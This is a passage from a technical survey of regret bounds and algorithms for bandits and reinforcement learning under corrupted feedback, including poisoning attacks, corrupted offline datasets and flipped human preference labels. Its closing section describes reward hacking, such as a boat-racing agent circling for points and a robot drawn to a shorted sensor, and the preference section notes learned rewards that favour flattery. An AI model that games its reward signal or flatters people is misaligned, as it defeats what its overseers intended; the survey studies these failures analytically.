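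In the example with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, a fixed budget of 1,600 is enough to attack a learner with an observed regret of 1,000. If ExpRb were given this budget and used a step size of √(K log K/T), the constants in Yang and colleagues' proof would bound its true regret at roughly 30,000, a tenth of the 299,400 that the unprotected learner incurs. Algorithms for arbitrary rewards can therefore benefit greatly from further protection against corrupted feedback.

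The factor K in the corruption term is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Di and Gu cite a lower bound of order KP from Bogunovic and colleagues for K unrelated arms. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary shows 0 the first P times the learner plays the good arm. The learner has to play an arm more than P times to rule out this attack, and it may have to do so for most of the K arms before it finds the good one. A weak adversary needs more corruption to hide the arm, because every round in which it shows a false reward counts toward P, whether or not the learner plays the arm. This is why BARBAT's corruption term in the previous section has no factor of K.

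Yang and colleagues' main regret formula uses true rewards for the comparator and the altered rewards it observes for the learner, as in the pricing paper by Chen and Wang. This makes sense in the routing example, where a flooded path really does delay the packets. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (2020), one reviewer found it more natural to corrupt only the observation and asked why the paper didn't focus on that case. The choice has little effect on the bound. The learner's true and altered totals differ by at most P, and both measures use the same true total for the comparator, so adding P to the bound gives a bound on true regret.

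### How ExpRb fared against an attacker without a budget

Ma and Zhou also ran their attack on ExpRb, with the same two arms and a million rounds. ExpRb needs an assumed budget, and they tried T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9. True regret in the table is half the number of times the learner played the target arm, since the gap between the arms is 0.5.

| Budget that ExpRb assumed | What the attacker spent | Share of rounds on the target | True regret |
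|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17,300 | 98.3% | 491,500 |
| 15,800 | 103,000 | 89.7% | 448,500 |
| 251,000 | 368,000 | 63.2% | 316,000 |

The attacker exceeded the assumed budget in every case, so ExpRb's guarantee never applied and the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment does show how the algorithm degrades when the attacker exceeds that budget. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that their attack has no fixed budget and that ExpRb is not a direct defence against it.

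The attacker must inject more corruption as the assumed budget rises, because a better-protected learner plays the good arm more often and each such play requires another false loss. In practice, the attack depends on whether the attacker can keep supplying these false losses. A botnet that can fake a response to every recommendation faces no limit of the kind ExpRb assumes, but someone who has to pay a reviewer each time may run out of money.

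Assuming a very large budget isn't a safe default either. With an assumed budget of 251,000, the bound would be several million even if the assumption were correct, while the largest possible true regret in this example is 500,000. In the harder case, where the target always had a loss of 1, ExpRb with this assumption played the two arms about equally often, so it did no better than choosing at random.

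Low true regret may also not protect everyone affected. Ma and Zhou give an example in which one arm has a loss of 1 − 1/√T and the other a loss of 1. Over a million rounds, always playing the worse arm gives a true regret of only 1,000, which is within the guarantee of a good adversarial bandit algorithm. But if the arms are two sellers' products, and an attack sends every customer to the second seller, the first seller loses all its sales. A platform that owes its sellers equal treatment should count plays of each arm as well as regret.

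### Linear rewards set by a second adversary

In a linear bandit, each action has d numerical features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. An advertisement's features might be its topic, length and price range, and the learner uses what it learns about one advertisement to judge similar ones. In the adversarial version, an adversary chooses new weights in every round. Liu and colleagues were the first to add a second adversary who corrupts the feedback and to obtain regret bounds linear in the corruption. They measure regret on the true rewards.

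The second adversary's changes can't always be treated as part of the first adversary's choice of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that new weights change all rewards linearly, while a corruption can follow any pattern. For instance, a fake click on one advertisement needn't correspond to any change in the value of its topic or length.

Di and Gu give two reasons why a strong adversary's corruption can't be absorbed into the adversarial rewards:

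- The corruption depends on the action the learner drew, so in general no set of weights fixed before the draw reproduces what the learner sees.
- The regret formula uses the true rewards. Even if some weights did reproduce the observations, low regret on those weights would be low regret on the wrong rewards.

The second reason applies more widely. In the ordinary bandit problem, every arm is its own feature, so any plan of altered rewards is linear and the first reason does not apply. In Ma and Zhou's attack, for example, Exp3's regret guarantee holds for the altered losses, but the learner still ends up on the worse arm.

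The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors in T. C is the corruption level, as before. Every algorithm in the table requires its corruption budget as an input.

| Work | True rewards | Adversary who alters the feedback | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | K separate arms, fixed before the run | Strong | √(KT log K) + KP |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear in d features, chosen round by round | Weak | d√T + √d·C |
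| Liu and colleagues | Linear in d features, chosen round by round | Strong | √(d³T) + dP |
| Di and Gu | Linear in d features, chosen round by round, K actions | Strong | √(dT log K) + dP |
| Di and Gu | Linear in d features, chosen round by round, general action set | Strong | d√T + dP |

With ten features, a million rounds and P = 1,000, Liu and colleagues' strong bound is about 41,600. They left open whether its first term could be lowered to d√T. Di and Gu show that it can. The resulting bound is 20,000, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

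The weak bound would be about 13,200 if C were also 1,000. That doesn't make it the better guarantee against a given attack, because C is never smaller than P and can be hundreds of times larger. For the attack with P = 1,600 and C = 800,000, the weak bound's corruption term exceeds a million with d = 2, while the strong bound's is 3,200.

Like ExpRb, the algorithms behind these bounds use a quantity that never shrinks. Liu and colleagues give actions whose features the learner has explored poorly a bonus based on a matrix that only grows, so it always covers the worst exploration so far. An earlier design calculated the bonus from each round separately, which led to a corruption term of √(dT·Σcₜ²), where cₜ is the largest change in round t. If the adversary makes changes of size 1 in 1,000 of a million rounds, that term is about 31,600√d, compared with 1,000√d for the newer design. Di and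 Gu give each action a "radius" that never shrinks and use it, instead of the inverse of the action's probability, to limit how far a false reward can shift the estimates.

These results do more to establish what rate is possible than to provide practical algorithms. Liu and colleagues think their algorithm for strong corruption is unlikely to run in polynomial time. They offer a faster one with regret of order d³√T + d^(5/2)·P, but with ten features and a million rounds, the first term alone is a million, as large as the number of rounds. For general action sets, Di and Gu obtain their bound by replacing the set with a fine grid of actions, whose size grows exponentially with d.

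### Policy regret: what the comparator would really have received

Regret is harder to interpret when the adversary reacts to the learner's choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the comparator's total as the loss of a player who secretly plays one arm while the adversary responds to a different sequence of plays. Nobody could carry out that strategy, so they propose a different measure, policy regret.

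Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the plays x₁ to xₜ, and let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's actual plays. The two measures differ only in the comparator's total:

Standard regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min_y E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

Policy regret = E[ Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) ] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

In the second formula, the comparator plays arm y from the start and receives the losses the adversary would have set in that case.

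Arora and colleagues show that a learner can have zero standard regret and still have large policy regret. Suppose the learner picks arm A in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the first play was A and to 0 otherwise, regardless of what the learner plays afterwards. All arms have equal losses in each round, so standard regret is zero. But a player who had started with another arm would have lost nothing, so over a million rounds the learner's policy regret is about 500,000. Every learner has to start with some arm, so the same construction works against any of them. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear policy regret against all adaptive adversaries.

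An algorithm can lower its standard regret by increasing the comparator's loss. If the adversary responds to a certain arm being played by giving every arm a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps playing that arm has standard regret near its minimum but incurs a loss of 1 in almost every round.

Policy regret under Ma and Zhou's attack depends on whether the attacker has a budget. In their original attack, the altered loss depends only on the current arm and round, not on past plays, so policy regret on the observed losses equals ordinary observed regret. In the worked example, this is at most 1,000, so it doesn't reveal the true regret of 299,400.

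Suppose the same attacker has a fixed budget of 1,600. A player who always chose the better arm would observe a loss of 1 for 2,000 rounds, until the budget ran out, and 0.2 after that, for a total of 2,000 + 998,000 × 0.2 = 201,600. The learner's observed total is 501,000, so its policy regret is 299,400. This equals its true regret because the attacker uses up the 1,600 in both runs. If the attacker's budget is P whatever the learner does, and the true losses don't depend on the learner's past choices, policy regret on observed losses can differ from true regret by at most 2P. The bound doesn't involve the far larger C, because both totals come from runs that could really take place.

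Arora and colleagues do obtain a positive result for adversaries with limited memory, whose losses depend only on the current play and the m plays before it. A penalty for switching arms is an example with m = 1. Their method groups the rounds into batches, plays a single arm throughout each batch and gives the underlying algorithm only the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that arm. For Exp3 with two arms, m = 1 and a million rounds, the batches are about 47 rounds long and the leading term of the policy-regret bound is about 43,000.

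This doesn't help against an attacker with a fixed budget, because the amount left in the budget depends on the entire history. The designer would again need both a method that accounts for the budget, such as ExpRb, and a bound on true regret.

True regret compares the learner with what the best single action would really have earned, provided that the true rewards don't depend on the learner's past plays. This condition holds in Gupta and colleagues' model, where the adversary can respond to past plays but the arms' true means stay fixed. It also holds for Yang and colleagues, whose first adversary sets all the true rewards in advance. Di and Gu let the first adversary respond to the learner as well, so low true regret in their model doesn't guarantee that the learner did nearly as well as it would have by playing the best single action from the start.

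## Reinforcement learning and the policy that is best in the clean environment

A bandit learner's choice affects only the current round's reward, while in reinforcement learning it also affects the situation the learner faces next. A run consists of T episodes of H steps each. At each step, the learner chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. The transitions are the probabilities of each new state, given the current state and action. The rewards and transitions make up the environment, called a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its average total reward per episode, which is at most H. A bandit is the special case with one-step episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) points out that bandits are simpler because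 they have no transitions to corrupt.

### False reports and altered episodes

Policies now take the place of arms. Let V(π) be the value of policy π in the clean environment, Ṽₜ(π) its value in the environment as the adversary altered it in episode t, and πₜ the policy the learner used. If π* has the highest clean value, true regret is

R_true = Σₜ [ V(π*) − V(πₜ) ].

The alternative is regret on the corrupted sequence of environments:

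R_seq = max_π Σₜ Ṽₜ(π) − Σₜ Ṽₜ(πₜ).

R_seq corresponds to observed regret in bandits. In reinforcement learning, though, some of the adversary's changes affect what actually happens to the learner as well as what it observes.

Suppose a clinic runs a ten-week treatment plan with one patient after another. Each patient is an episode, each week is a step, the state is the patient's condition, the action is a dose and the reward is a health score. If a clerk enters a wrong score, only the record is false. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives another example of corruption, patients who don't follow their prescriptions. A patient who skips her pills in week one is actually in a different condition in week two, and this affects the rest of her treatment, so her episode doesn't come from the clean environment.

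True regret measures how good the clinic's plans would have been if every patient had followed them, which is hypothetical for the patients who skipped their pills. R_seq compares the clinic's choices with the best single plan for the patients who actually came, judged by the recorded scores. A clinic that wants a plan for patients who take their pills should use true regret. But if future patients will skip pills as often as these did, skipping is part of the environment, and the clinic shouldn't treat it as corruption.

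Neither formula fits a run with both a careless clerk and careless patients. The clinic would then want the true health scores along the courses the illnesses actually took, which means true rewards with altered transitions. None of the online papers below uses this combination, but the next calculation shows how to get it from either standard measure.

### How far corruption can move a policy's value

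Fix a policy π and one altered episode. Compare the two environments step by step, following the path that the learner takes in the altered one:

Ṽₜ(π) − V(π) = E[ Σₕ (r̃ₜ − r)(sₕ, aₕ) + Σₕ Σₛ′ (p̃ₜ − p)(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ].

Here r and p are the clean rewards and transitions, and r̃ₜ and p̃ₜ are the altered ones. Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the clean value of following π from state s′ for the H − h steps remaining after step h.

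1. A change of c to the reward at one step moves the policy's value by at most c.
2. If the adversary moves a probability q from some next states to others at step h, the value moves by at most q(H − h), because the learner may lose or gain up to 1 in every remaining step.
3. Let C_r be the sum, over all steps of all episodes, of the largest change to a reward, and C_p the same sum for the largest probability moved. Over the whole run, any policy's total value moves by at most C_r + H·C_p.
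4. The 2C inequality for bandits therefore becomes

R_true ≤ R_seq + 2(C_r + H·C_p).

If H = 10 and the adversary makes a change of 0.1 in one step of each of 1,000 episodes, C_r and C_p are each at most 100. When the adversary alters rewards, conversion adds at most 200 to the regret bound. When it alters transitions, the formula gives at most 2,000, but the exact maximum is 1,800 because only nine steps remain after the first.

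The following environment reaches that maximum. At the first step, action A leads to a good state with probability 0.7 and action B leads there with probability 0.5. The good state gives a reward of 1 in each of the nine remaining steps and the other state gives none, so the clean values of A and B are 6.3 and 4.5. The adversary changes both probabilities to 0.6, which gives both actions a value of 5.4. A learner that always chooses B has R_seq = 0 and a true regret of 1,800.

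The effect of an attack on the transitions depends on when it happens. The same change moves a policy's value by at most 0.2 at step 8 and has no effect at the last step. A change to a reward has the same effect on the value at any step.

The two parts of the bound can also be used separately. The measure with true rewards and altered transitions differs from R_seq by at most 2C_r when both use the same comparator, and from true regret by at most 2H·C_p. A clinic that trusts its patients' conditions but not its clerk therefore needs only the 2C_r term, which covers the clerk's errors.

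### Three definitions of regret for online learning

**A different comparator for every episode.** Lykouris and Simchowitz's paper was the first on reinforcement learning with corruption in both rewards and transitions. It measures the learner against a benchmark that knows the environment of each episode in advance:

Σₜ [ max_π Ṽₜ(π) − Ṽₜ(πₜ) ].

C is the number of altered episodes. In all other episodes this regret equals true regret, and in an altered episode both lie between 0 and H, so the two totals differ by at most CH. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues apply this bound first and then analyze true regret. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, list that paper among those that define regret in the clean environment, which describes its proof but not its formula for regret.

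An adversary can always force a regret of order CH on this measure. In each altered episode, it sets the reward at every step to 1 for the action the learner is least likely to choose and to 0 for the others. No learner could have predicted which action would be rewarded, so this part of the regret barely reflects how well the learner learned.

Bandit methods don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. A bandit algorithm can discard bad arms and try the rest at random, but if only one sequence of ten two-way choices leads to a reward, random play finds it on average once in 1,024 episodes. The 2019 algorithm adapts the 2018 bandit method of Lykouris and colleagues, in which slower copies overrule faster ones, by having the copies choose actions optimistically, as UCB1 does. Its regret is of order (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment. The paper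 by Chen, Du and Jamieson improved this to √T + C², but its algorithm's running time grows with the number of policies.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as R_true and obtain a bound of order √T + C without knowing C. With T = 1,000,000 episodes and C = 2,000, √T + C is 3,000, while C² alone is 4,000,000, which is more than the number of episodes.

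The method runs several copies of an algorithm that needs a corruption budget as an input. The learner gives each copy twice the budget of the previous one and picks it about half as often. Rarely used copies are exposed to little corruption, as in the 2018 method, so all the copies can use roughly the same small allowance for corruption. If a copy with a low budget earns clearly less reward than one with a higher budget, the learner treats the lower budget as too small and drops that copy.

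The comparison between copies uses observed rewards. Each copy must also satisfy a condition that limits its observed regret against the policy that is best in the clean environment. Switching from observed to true regret adds a term of order C, which the bound already contains.

Wei and colleagues divide all rewards by H, so the total reward in an episode is at most 1. They also measure corruption differently, taking for each episode H times the largest change the adversary causes, at any state and action, in a one-step forecast of reward plus future value. In the ten-step example, altered rewards give C = 100 and altered transitions give C = 1,000. A learner can lose at most 1,000 over 1,000 episodes on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing under the transition attack.

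They also replace √T by 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is now the gap in value between the best policy and the second best. This gap can be tiny. If the second-best policy is wrong only in a state that the learner reaches in 1% of episodes, and the mistake lowers the reward by 0.1, the gap is 0.001. Then 1/Δ is 1,000, which is smaller than √T only after a million episodes.

**The corrupted sequence.** Jin and colleagues use R_seq, which compares the learner with one fixed policy. If the transitions stay the same, the learner can keep this regret to order √T, as with Exp3 in bandits, even if an adversary chooses the rewards freely in every episode. Regret can be far larger when the transitions change arbitrarily. The paper cites a lower bound of order √(2ᴴ·T) or T, whichever is smaller. With H = 20 steps and T = 1,000,000 episodes, √(2ᴴ·T) is just above a million, so regret can grow in proportion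 to the number of episodes.

Their bound is therefore of order √T + C_p, with no term for reward corruption. Converted to true regret, it becomes √T + C_p + C_r, which they describe as unavoidable for that measure. Wei and colleagues' bound, converted in the other direction, keeps its reward term and can be of order T even if the transitions are uncorrupted. A bound on R_seq is the stronger starting point here, as a √C bound on observed regret was in the expert problem.

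Like Exp3, the algorithm divides observed losses by probabilities, here the probabilities of reaching each state and action. It also uses bonuses, as ExpRb does, to protect rarely visited state-action pairs. It can't identify which episodes the adversary altered, but a budget of C_p covers only a limited number of completely altered episodes. So for each range of visiting probabilities, it adds the largest bonus that could be necessary for that many episodes and then stops. This version needs C_p as an input, but a second layer of competing copies removes that requirement.

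When C_p is known, the self-bounding argument also extends to episodes. Regret against the policy π* is then of order U + √(U·C_r) + C_p, where U grows with the logarithm of T and the reciprocals of the gaps.

In this paper, C_p adds up the changes to all probabilities, so moving 0.1 from one state to another counts as 0.2. More importantly, it measures the changes from whichever fixed transitions make the total smallest, and these need not be the clean ones. In the example with the good state, the adversary makes the same change in all 1,000 episodes, so the altered transitions are themselves fixed and C_p is zero. The guarantee on R_seq is then as good as if there had been no attack, but true regret can still be 1,800. A designer who converts the bound into one on true regret has to measure C_p from the clean environment.

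| Work | Comparator | Environment that scores the policies | Bound on its own measure | Bound on true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | Best policy for each episode | As altered | (1 + C)√T + C² | (1 + C)√T + C² |
| Wei and colleagues | Best policy in the clean environment | Clean | √T + C | √T + C |
| Jin and colleagues | Best fixed policy in hindsight | As altered | √T + C_p | √T + C_p + C_r |

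The table leaves out large factors for the size of the environment. For an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the corruption term in Jin and colleagues' first theorem is about eight million times C_p, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wei and colleagues' bound for a finite number of states multiplies C by 100 and by further powers of H. Neither theorem gives a usable bound for a clinic with a few thousand patients.

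With infinitely many states, a bound can instead depend on the number of features that describe them. Wei and colleagues reach √T + C here too, but only with an algorithm that is too slow to run. Their fast algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T). For a million episodes and C = 1,000, that is about 31,600 instead of 2,000.

### Learning from a corrupted dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying any actions itself. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The measure is the clean value of the comparator minus the clean value of the policy the learner produces, with no sum over episodes.

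An adversary who edits a log doesn't change what happened, even by editing the recorded transitions. The argument for scoring the learner on altered episodes therefore no longer applies, and the clean environment is the obvious choice as long as the policy will run there.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary inspect all N records and replace a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. They prove that the loss can be of order dHε no matter how many records there are, even if the adversary alters only the rewards. Here d is the number of features, or the number of state–action pairs if the learner treats each pair separately.

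Suppose there are 100 such pairs, 100,000 records and ε = 0.1%.

1. At least one pair has no more than 1,000 records.
2. The adversary spends all of its 100 replacements on that pair, which can raise its average reward by 0.1.
3. Another pair has a true reward 0.05 higher than the first pair's, so the inflated average is now 0.05 above it.
4. The learner can't tell whether the records are honest and the first pair is better, or whether they are false and it is worse. Whichever it believes, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases, or 0.5 over ten steps.

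A larger dataset doesn't help, because the adversary can still corrupt 0.1% of the records. At ε = 1% the adversary could replace every record of that pair.

The proposed algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates reward plus future value by regression that tolerates a share of arbitrary records. If the data cover every direction of the feature space as evenly as possible, the bound on the loss that remains with unlimited data is of order H³dε. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². In the example above, the bound would be about 100, which is ten times the value of a perfect episode and therefore uninformative.

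When the data cover only part of the environment, the algorithm must be given ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement in general. Wei and colleagues' online method doesn't need ε because it tests its guesses in new episodes, which an offline learner can't collect.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) also compares the algorithm's output with the best policy for the uncorrupted environment, but measures the total size of the corruption, ζ, over n episodes. Corruption adds a loss of order ζ/n, divided by a coefficient that depends on the data and the class of functions the learner may fit. If the dataset doubles while ζ and the coefficient stay the same, this added loss halves. The algorithm also needs to know the corruption level.

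### Corrupted human preferences

Sometimes nobody can write down a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outcomes instead, and the learner infers a reward from their answers, which an adversary can corrupt.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that acts in episodes. After each episode, a person compares it with a fixed reference episode. The probability that she prefers the new episode rises with its true reward minus the reference's. The adversary sees her answer and can flip it, up to C times in the whole run, and the learner receives only the possibly flipped answer.

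Their benchmark is the reward underlying the comparisons before any are flipped. Observed regret has no natural counterpart here, because a flipped answer yields no reward and the learner never sees a numerical reward. The 2C inequality doesn't apply either, because C counts flipped answers, and a flipped answer has no fixed size in units of reward.

The objective also differs from the usual one. Instead of a policy's average reward, Ni and Lai use the average over its worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. If α is that share, d the number of features and κ the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities, regret is of order

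(d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα)

when the learner knows the transitions. Moving from all outcomes (α = 1) to the worst tenth multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the corruption term by 10. A flipped answer can distort the estimated reward of exactly those episodes that make up the worst tenth, and each of them counts ten times as much as before.

The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the learner has little data on the features involved, because a false answer could do the most damage there. It fixes the weight before the answer arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted version had consistently lower regret than the same method without weights. The algorithm requires an upper bound on C in advance.

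In this model, "clean" only means that nobody flipped the answers. Suppose 1,000 people compare two versions of a report, 200 of them honestly prefer whichever is more flattering, and an intruder flips another 100 answers. The benchmark is based on the answers before the flips, so it still includes the 200 that favour flattery. A policy with no regret is therefore the best one under a reward that partly favours flattery. The model also assumes that a single reward explains everyone's answers. If the raters disagree systematically, a designer has to decide whose preferences the reward should represent before true regret is meaningful.

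That decision becomes harder to avoid in two other settings. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) concerns feedback from several sources, so a benchmark must be based on one source or some combination of them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) concerns several agents that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Agents with different interests can't share one reward, so a policy that is best for one agent may be poor for another.

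## Guarantees on true reward when corruption is large or unlimited

Bounds on true regret that are linear in C are useless when C is of order T. A useful guarantee is still possible if the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of each arm's observed rewards, or if the learner can check some rewards itself. Without either, the learner needs another reason to trust some rewards more than others.

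### A limited share of false readings

CRIMED, the algorithm by Agrawal and colleagues, relies on a limit on the rate of false readings rather than their total size. Each reading is false with probability ε, and the distribution of the false readings can change from arm to arm and round to round. The true rewards are normally distributed with known variance, taken as 1 here. If the false readings are wrong by a fixed amount, the total corruption grows at least in proportion to T, yet CRIMED's true regret is of order log T.

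This doesn't contradict the lower bound that is linear in C, because the adversary in that proof completely hides which arm is better until its budget runs out. When the arms' true rewards are 1 and 0, it must falsify half of the observed rewards to do this, and CRIMED requires ε to be below one half.

Arms with closer mean rewards are easier to confuse. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5, and otherwise they give 0. The adversary replaces a share ε of A's observed rewards with 0 and the same share of B's with 1.

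- At ε = 10%, A appears to pay 63% of the time and B 55%. A still looks better, so a learner with enough readings will find it, however long the corruption lasts.
- At ε = 1/6, both appear to pay 58.3% of the time. The learner would see exactly the same readings if B were the better arm, so in one of the two cases it loses 0.2 in at least half of all rounds on average.

For normal rewards, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the adversary can make two arms look identical exactly when their gap is at most

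Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution. (The paper's introduction has a misprinted version of this formula that gives a negative gap.) The next table applies their results to two arms with a gap of 1 over a million rounds.

| Share of false readings | Δ_min | Plays of the worse arm, leading term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 |
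| 10% | 0.28 | 98 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 580 |
| 27.7% | 1.00 | No logarithmic bound |

The last column is log T divided by a measure of how much information one reading gives about which arm is better, when the adversary chooses the false readings that best hide the difference. In the long run, no algorithm that does reasonably well on every instance can guarantee fewer plays, and CRIMED matches this limit.

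CRIMED estimates each arm by the median of its readings. A single extreme false reading can ruin an average, but a share ε of false readings moves the median of a normal distribution by at most Δ_min/2. If the gap between two arms' true means is larger than Δ_min, their medians therefore stay in the right order. The learner can then identify the best arm, even though it may never find out the true means, however much data it has. If the gap is smaller, a learner that follows the highest median may choose the wrong arm forever, but apart from sampling error it loses at most Δ_min per round, which is 0.025 when 1% of readings are false.

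The guarantee for finite runs is much weaker than it appears from the table. Its divisor contains a correction that shrinks extremely slowly, with a triple logarithm of T. At a million rounds, the correction in the 10% row is about 3.8 and is subtracted from 0.14, so the divisor is negative and the theorem gives no bound.

The evidence for shorter runs comes from simulations. Agrawal and colleagues used three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1% false readings, over 10,000 rounds. In one setting, the false readings averaged 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best, which gave the 0.9 arm the highest observed mean. CRIMED's regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of a similar algorithm based on plain averages grew linearly. The test was fairly easy, since gaps of 0.1 are about eight times the critical gap for these arms.

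A designer should check three conditions before relying on this result.

- The limit on false readings must hold for every arm separately. In the earlier attack on two arms with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the attacker falsified at most 0.2% of all readings, but these included every reading of the better arm.
- The learner must know an upper bound on ε that is below one half. At one half, A's readings mixed with draws from B's distribution look the same as B's mixed with draws from A's.
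- The rewards must be roughly symmetric. Two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 both have a median of 1, so the median can't separate them. Agrawal and colleagues expect asymmetric rewards to be much harder in general, though for rewards between 0 and 1 a plain average is enough if the gap exceeds ε/(1 − ε).

### Checking a small number of rewards

A learner that can obtain some true rewards doesn't need any limit on the attacker. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a strong attacker who can alter every reward the learner sees. But in any round, the learner can pay to verify the reward through an audit or a secure connection and see its true value.

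Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, has two phases:

1. The learner tries the arms and verifies every reward, until the probability of picking the wrong arm is at most 1/T.
2. It plays the arm it picked for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards.

The attacker can falsify everything in the second phase, but the learner no longer uses that information. With fixed gaps, the average number of verified rounds is of order Σ log T/Δ(a)², summed over the worse arms. The average true regret is of order Σ log T/Δ(a), the usual rate for stochastic bandits without corruption.

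In the attack with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the unprotected learner had a true regret of at least 299,400 over a million rounds. Suppose instead that the learner can verify rewards and is given the gap of 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean, 154 verified plays of each arm reduce the probability of choosing the wrong arm to one in a million. The learner then uses 308 verified rounds and has a true regret of about 46. A learner that isn't given the gap needs more verified rounds, but the number is of the same order.

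Rangi and colleagues also prove that order log T verified rounds are necessary. If a learner verifies only about (log T)^(1−α) rounds, for some α between 0 and 1, an attacker can push its regret above order log T. Secure-ETC verifies order log T rounds on average, but an unlucky run may keep exploring, and therefore verifying, until the end. To avoid this, the paper offers Secure-UCB, which mixes verified exploration with ordinary play. Its regret and average number of verified rounds are of the same order as Secure-ETC's.

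Many designers can verify only a fixed number of rounds. If the learner can verify at most B rounds and the attacker has no limit, the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). Each arm gets about B/K verified readings, which are too few to detect gaps smaller than about √(K/B), and the attacker can make all the other readings uninformative. This bound is consistent with the logarithmic result, which assumes a fixed gap. Guaranteeing regret of order √T at every gap would require verifying a constant share of the rounds.

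If one check counts as much as one unit of regret, the number of checks plus the regret over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

Rangi and colleagues designed Secure-BARBAR for the case where both the learner's checks and the attacker's corruption are limited. It follows BARBAR, but also keeps an average of verified rewards for each arm and keeps later estimates close to that average. They summarise its regret against a weak attacker as the smaller of C and T/√B, up to logarithmic factors. With B = 10,000 checks and a million rounds, T/√B is 10,000, which is less than C if the attacker completely falsifies more than 1% of the rounds.

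At this scale, with two arms, failure probabilities of 5% and a hidden constant of 1, the logarithmic factors bring the full term that replaces C to about 900,000. A simpler method does far better against heavy corruption. It verifies 5,000 plays of each arm and then commits to the better one, and its average true regret is at most about 6,100 for any gap and any attacker. Secure-BARBAR therefore seems worth considering mainly when C may be small.

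### When the corruption depends on the state

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) starts without a budget, a limited rate or any verified rewards. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the learner sees

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a function that may turn any reward into any other. In this formula, C is the corruption function and not the total corruption. A corrupt state gives the same false reading on every visit. The paper uses true regret as its measure.

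In this model, the learner can cause most of the corruption itself. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark used, an agent learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. A learner that seeks high readings will spend nearly all its time in such a state, so the total corruption grows in proportion to the length of the run even if only one state is corrupt.

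Their main theorem is negative. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. Replace every true reward r by 1 − r, and change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
2. The learner sees the same readings in both environments, so it behaves in the same way.
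3. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to exactly 1 per step. Whatever it gains in one, it loses in the other.
4. The average of its two regrets is therefore half the difference between the best and worst possible totals, and the larger of the two regrets is at least this average.

Suppose the robot spends 1,000 steps in the shower or the kitchen, where it observes rewards of 1 and 0.6. If these are the true rewards, each step in the kitchen adds 0.4 to its regret. If each true reward is instead 1 minus the observed one, the shower gives 0 and the kitchen 0.4, so each step in the shower adds 0.4. The regrets in the two cases always add up to 400, so at least one is 200 or more. Spending half the time in each room gives a regret of 200 in both cases, and learning can't lower this worst case because the robot observes the same rewards in both.

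One objection is that this worst case includes absurd corruptions, such as a sensor that inverts every reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "not surprising", because observed rewards carry no information about true rewards if any corruption is possible. They take this as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. They reject the natural assumption that observed and true rewards are always close, because all of their examples violate it.

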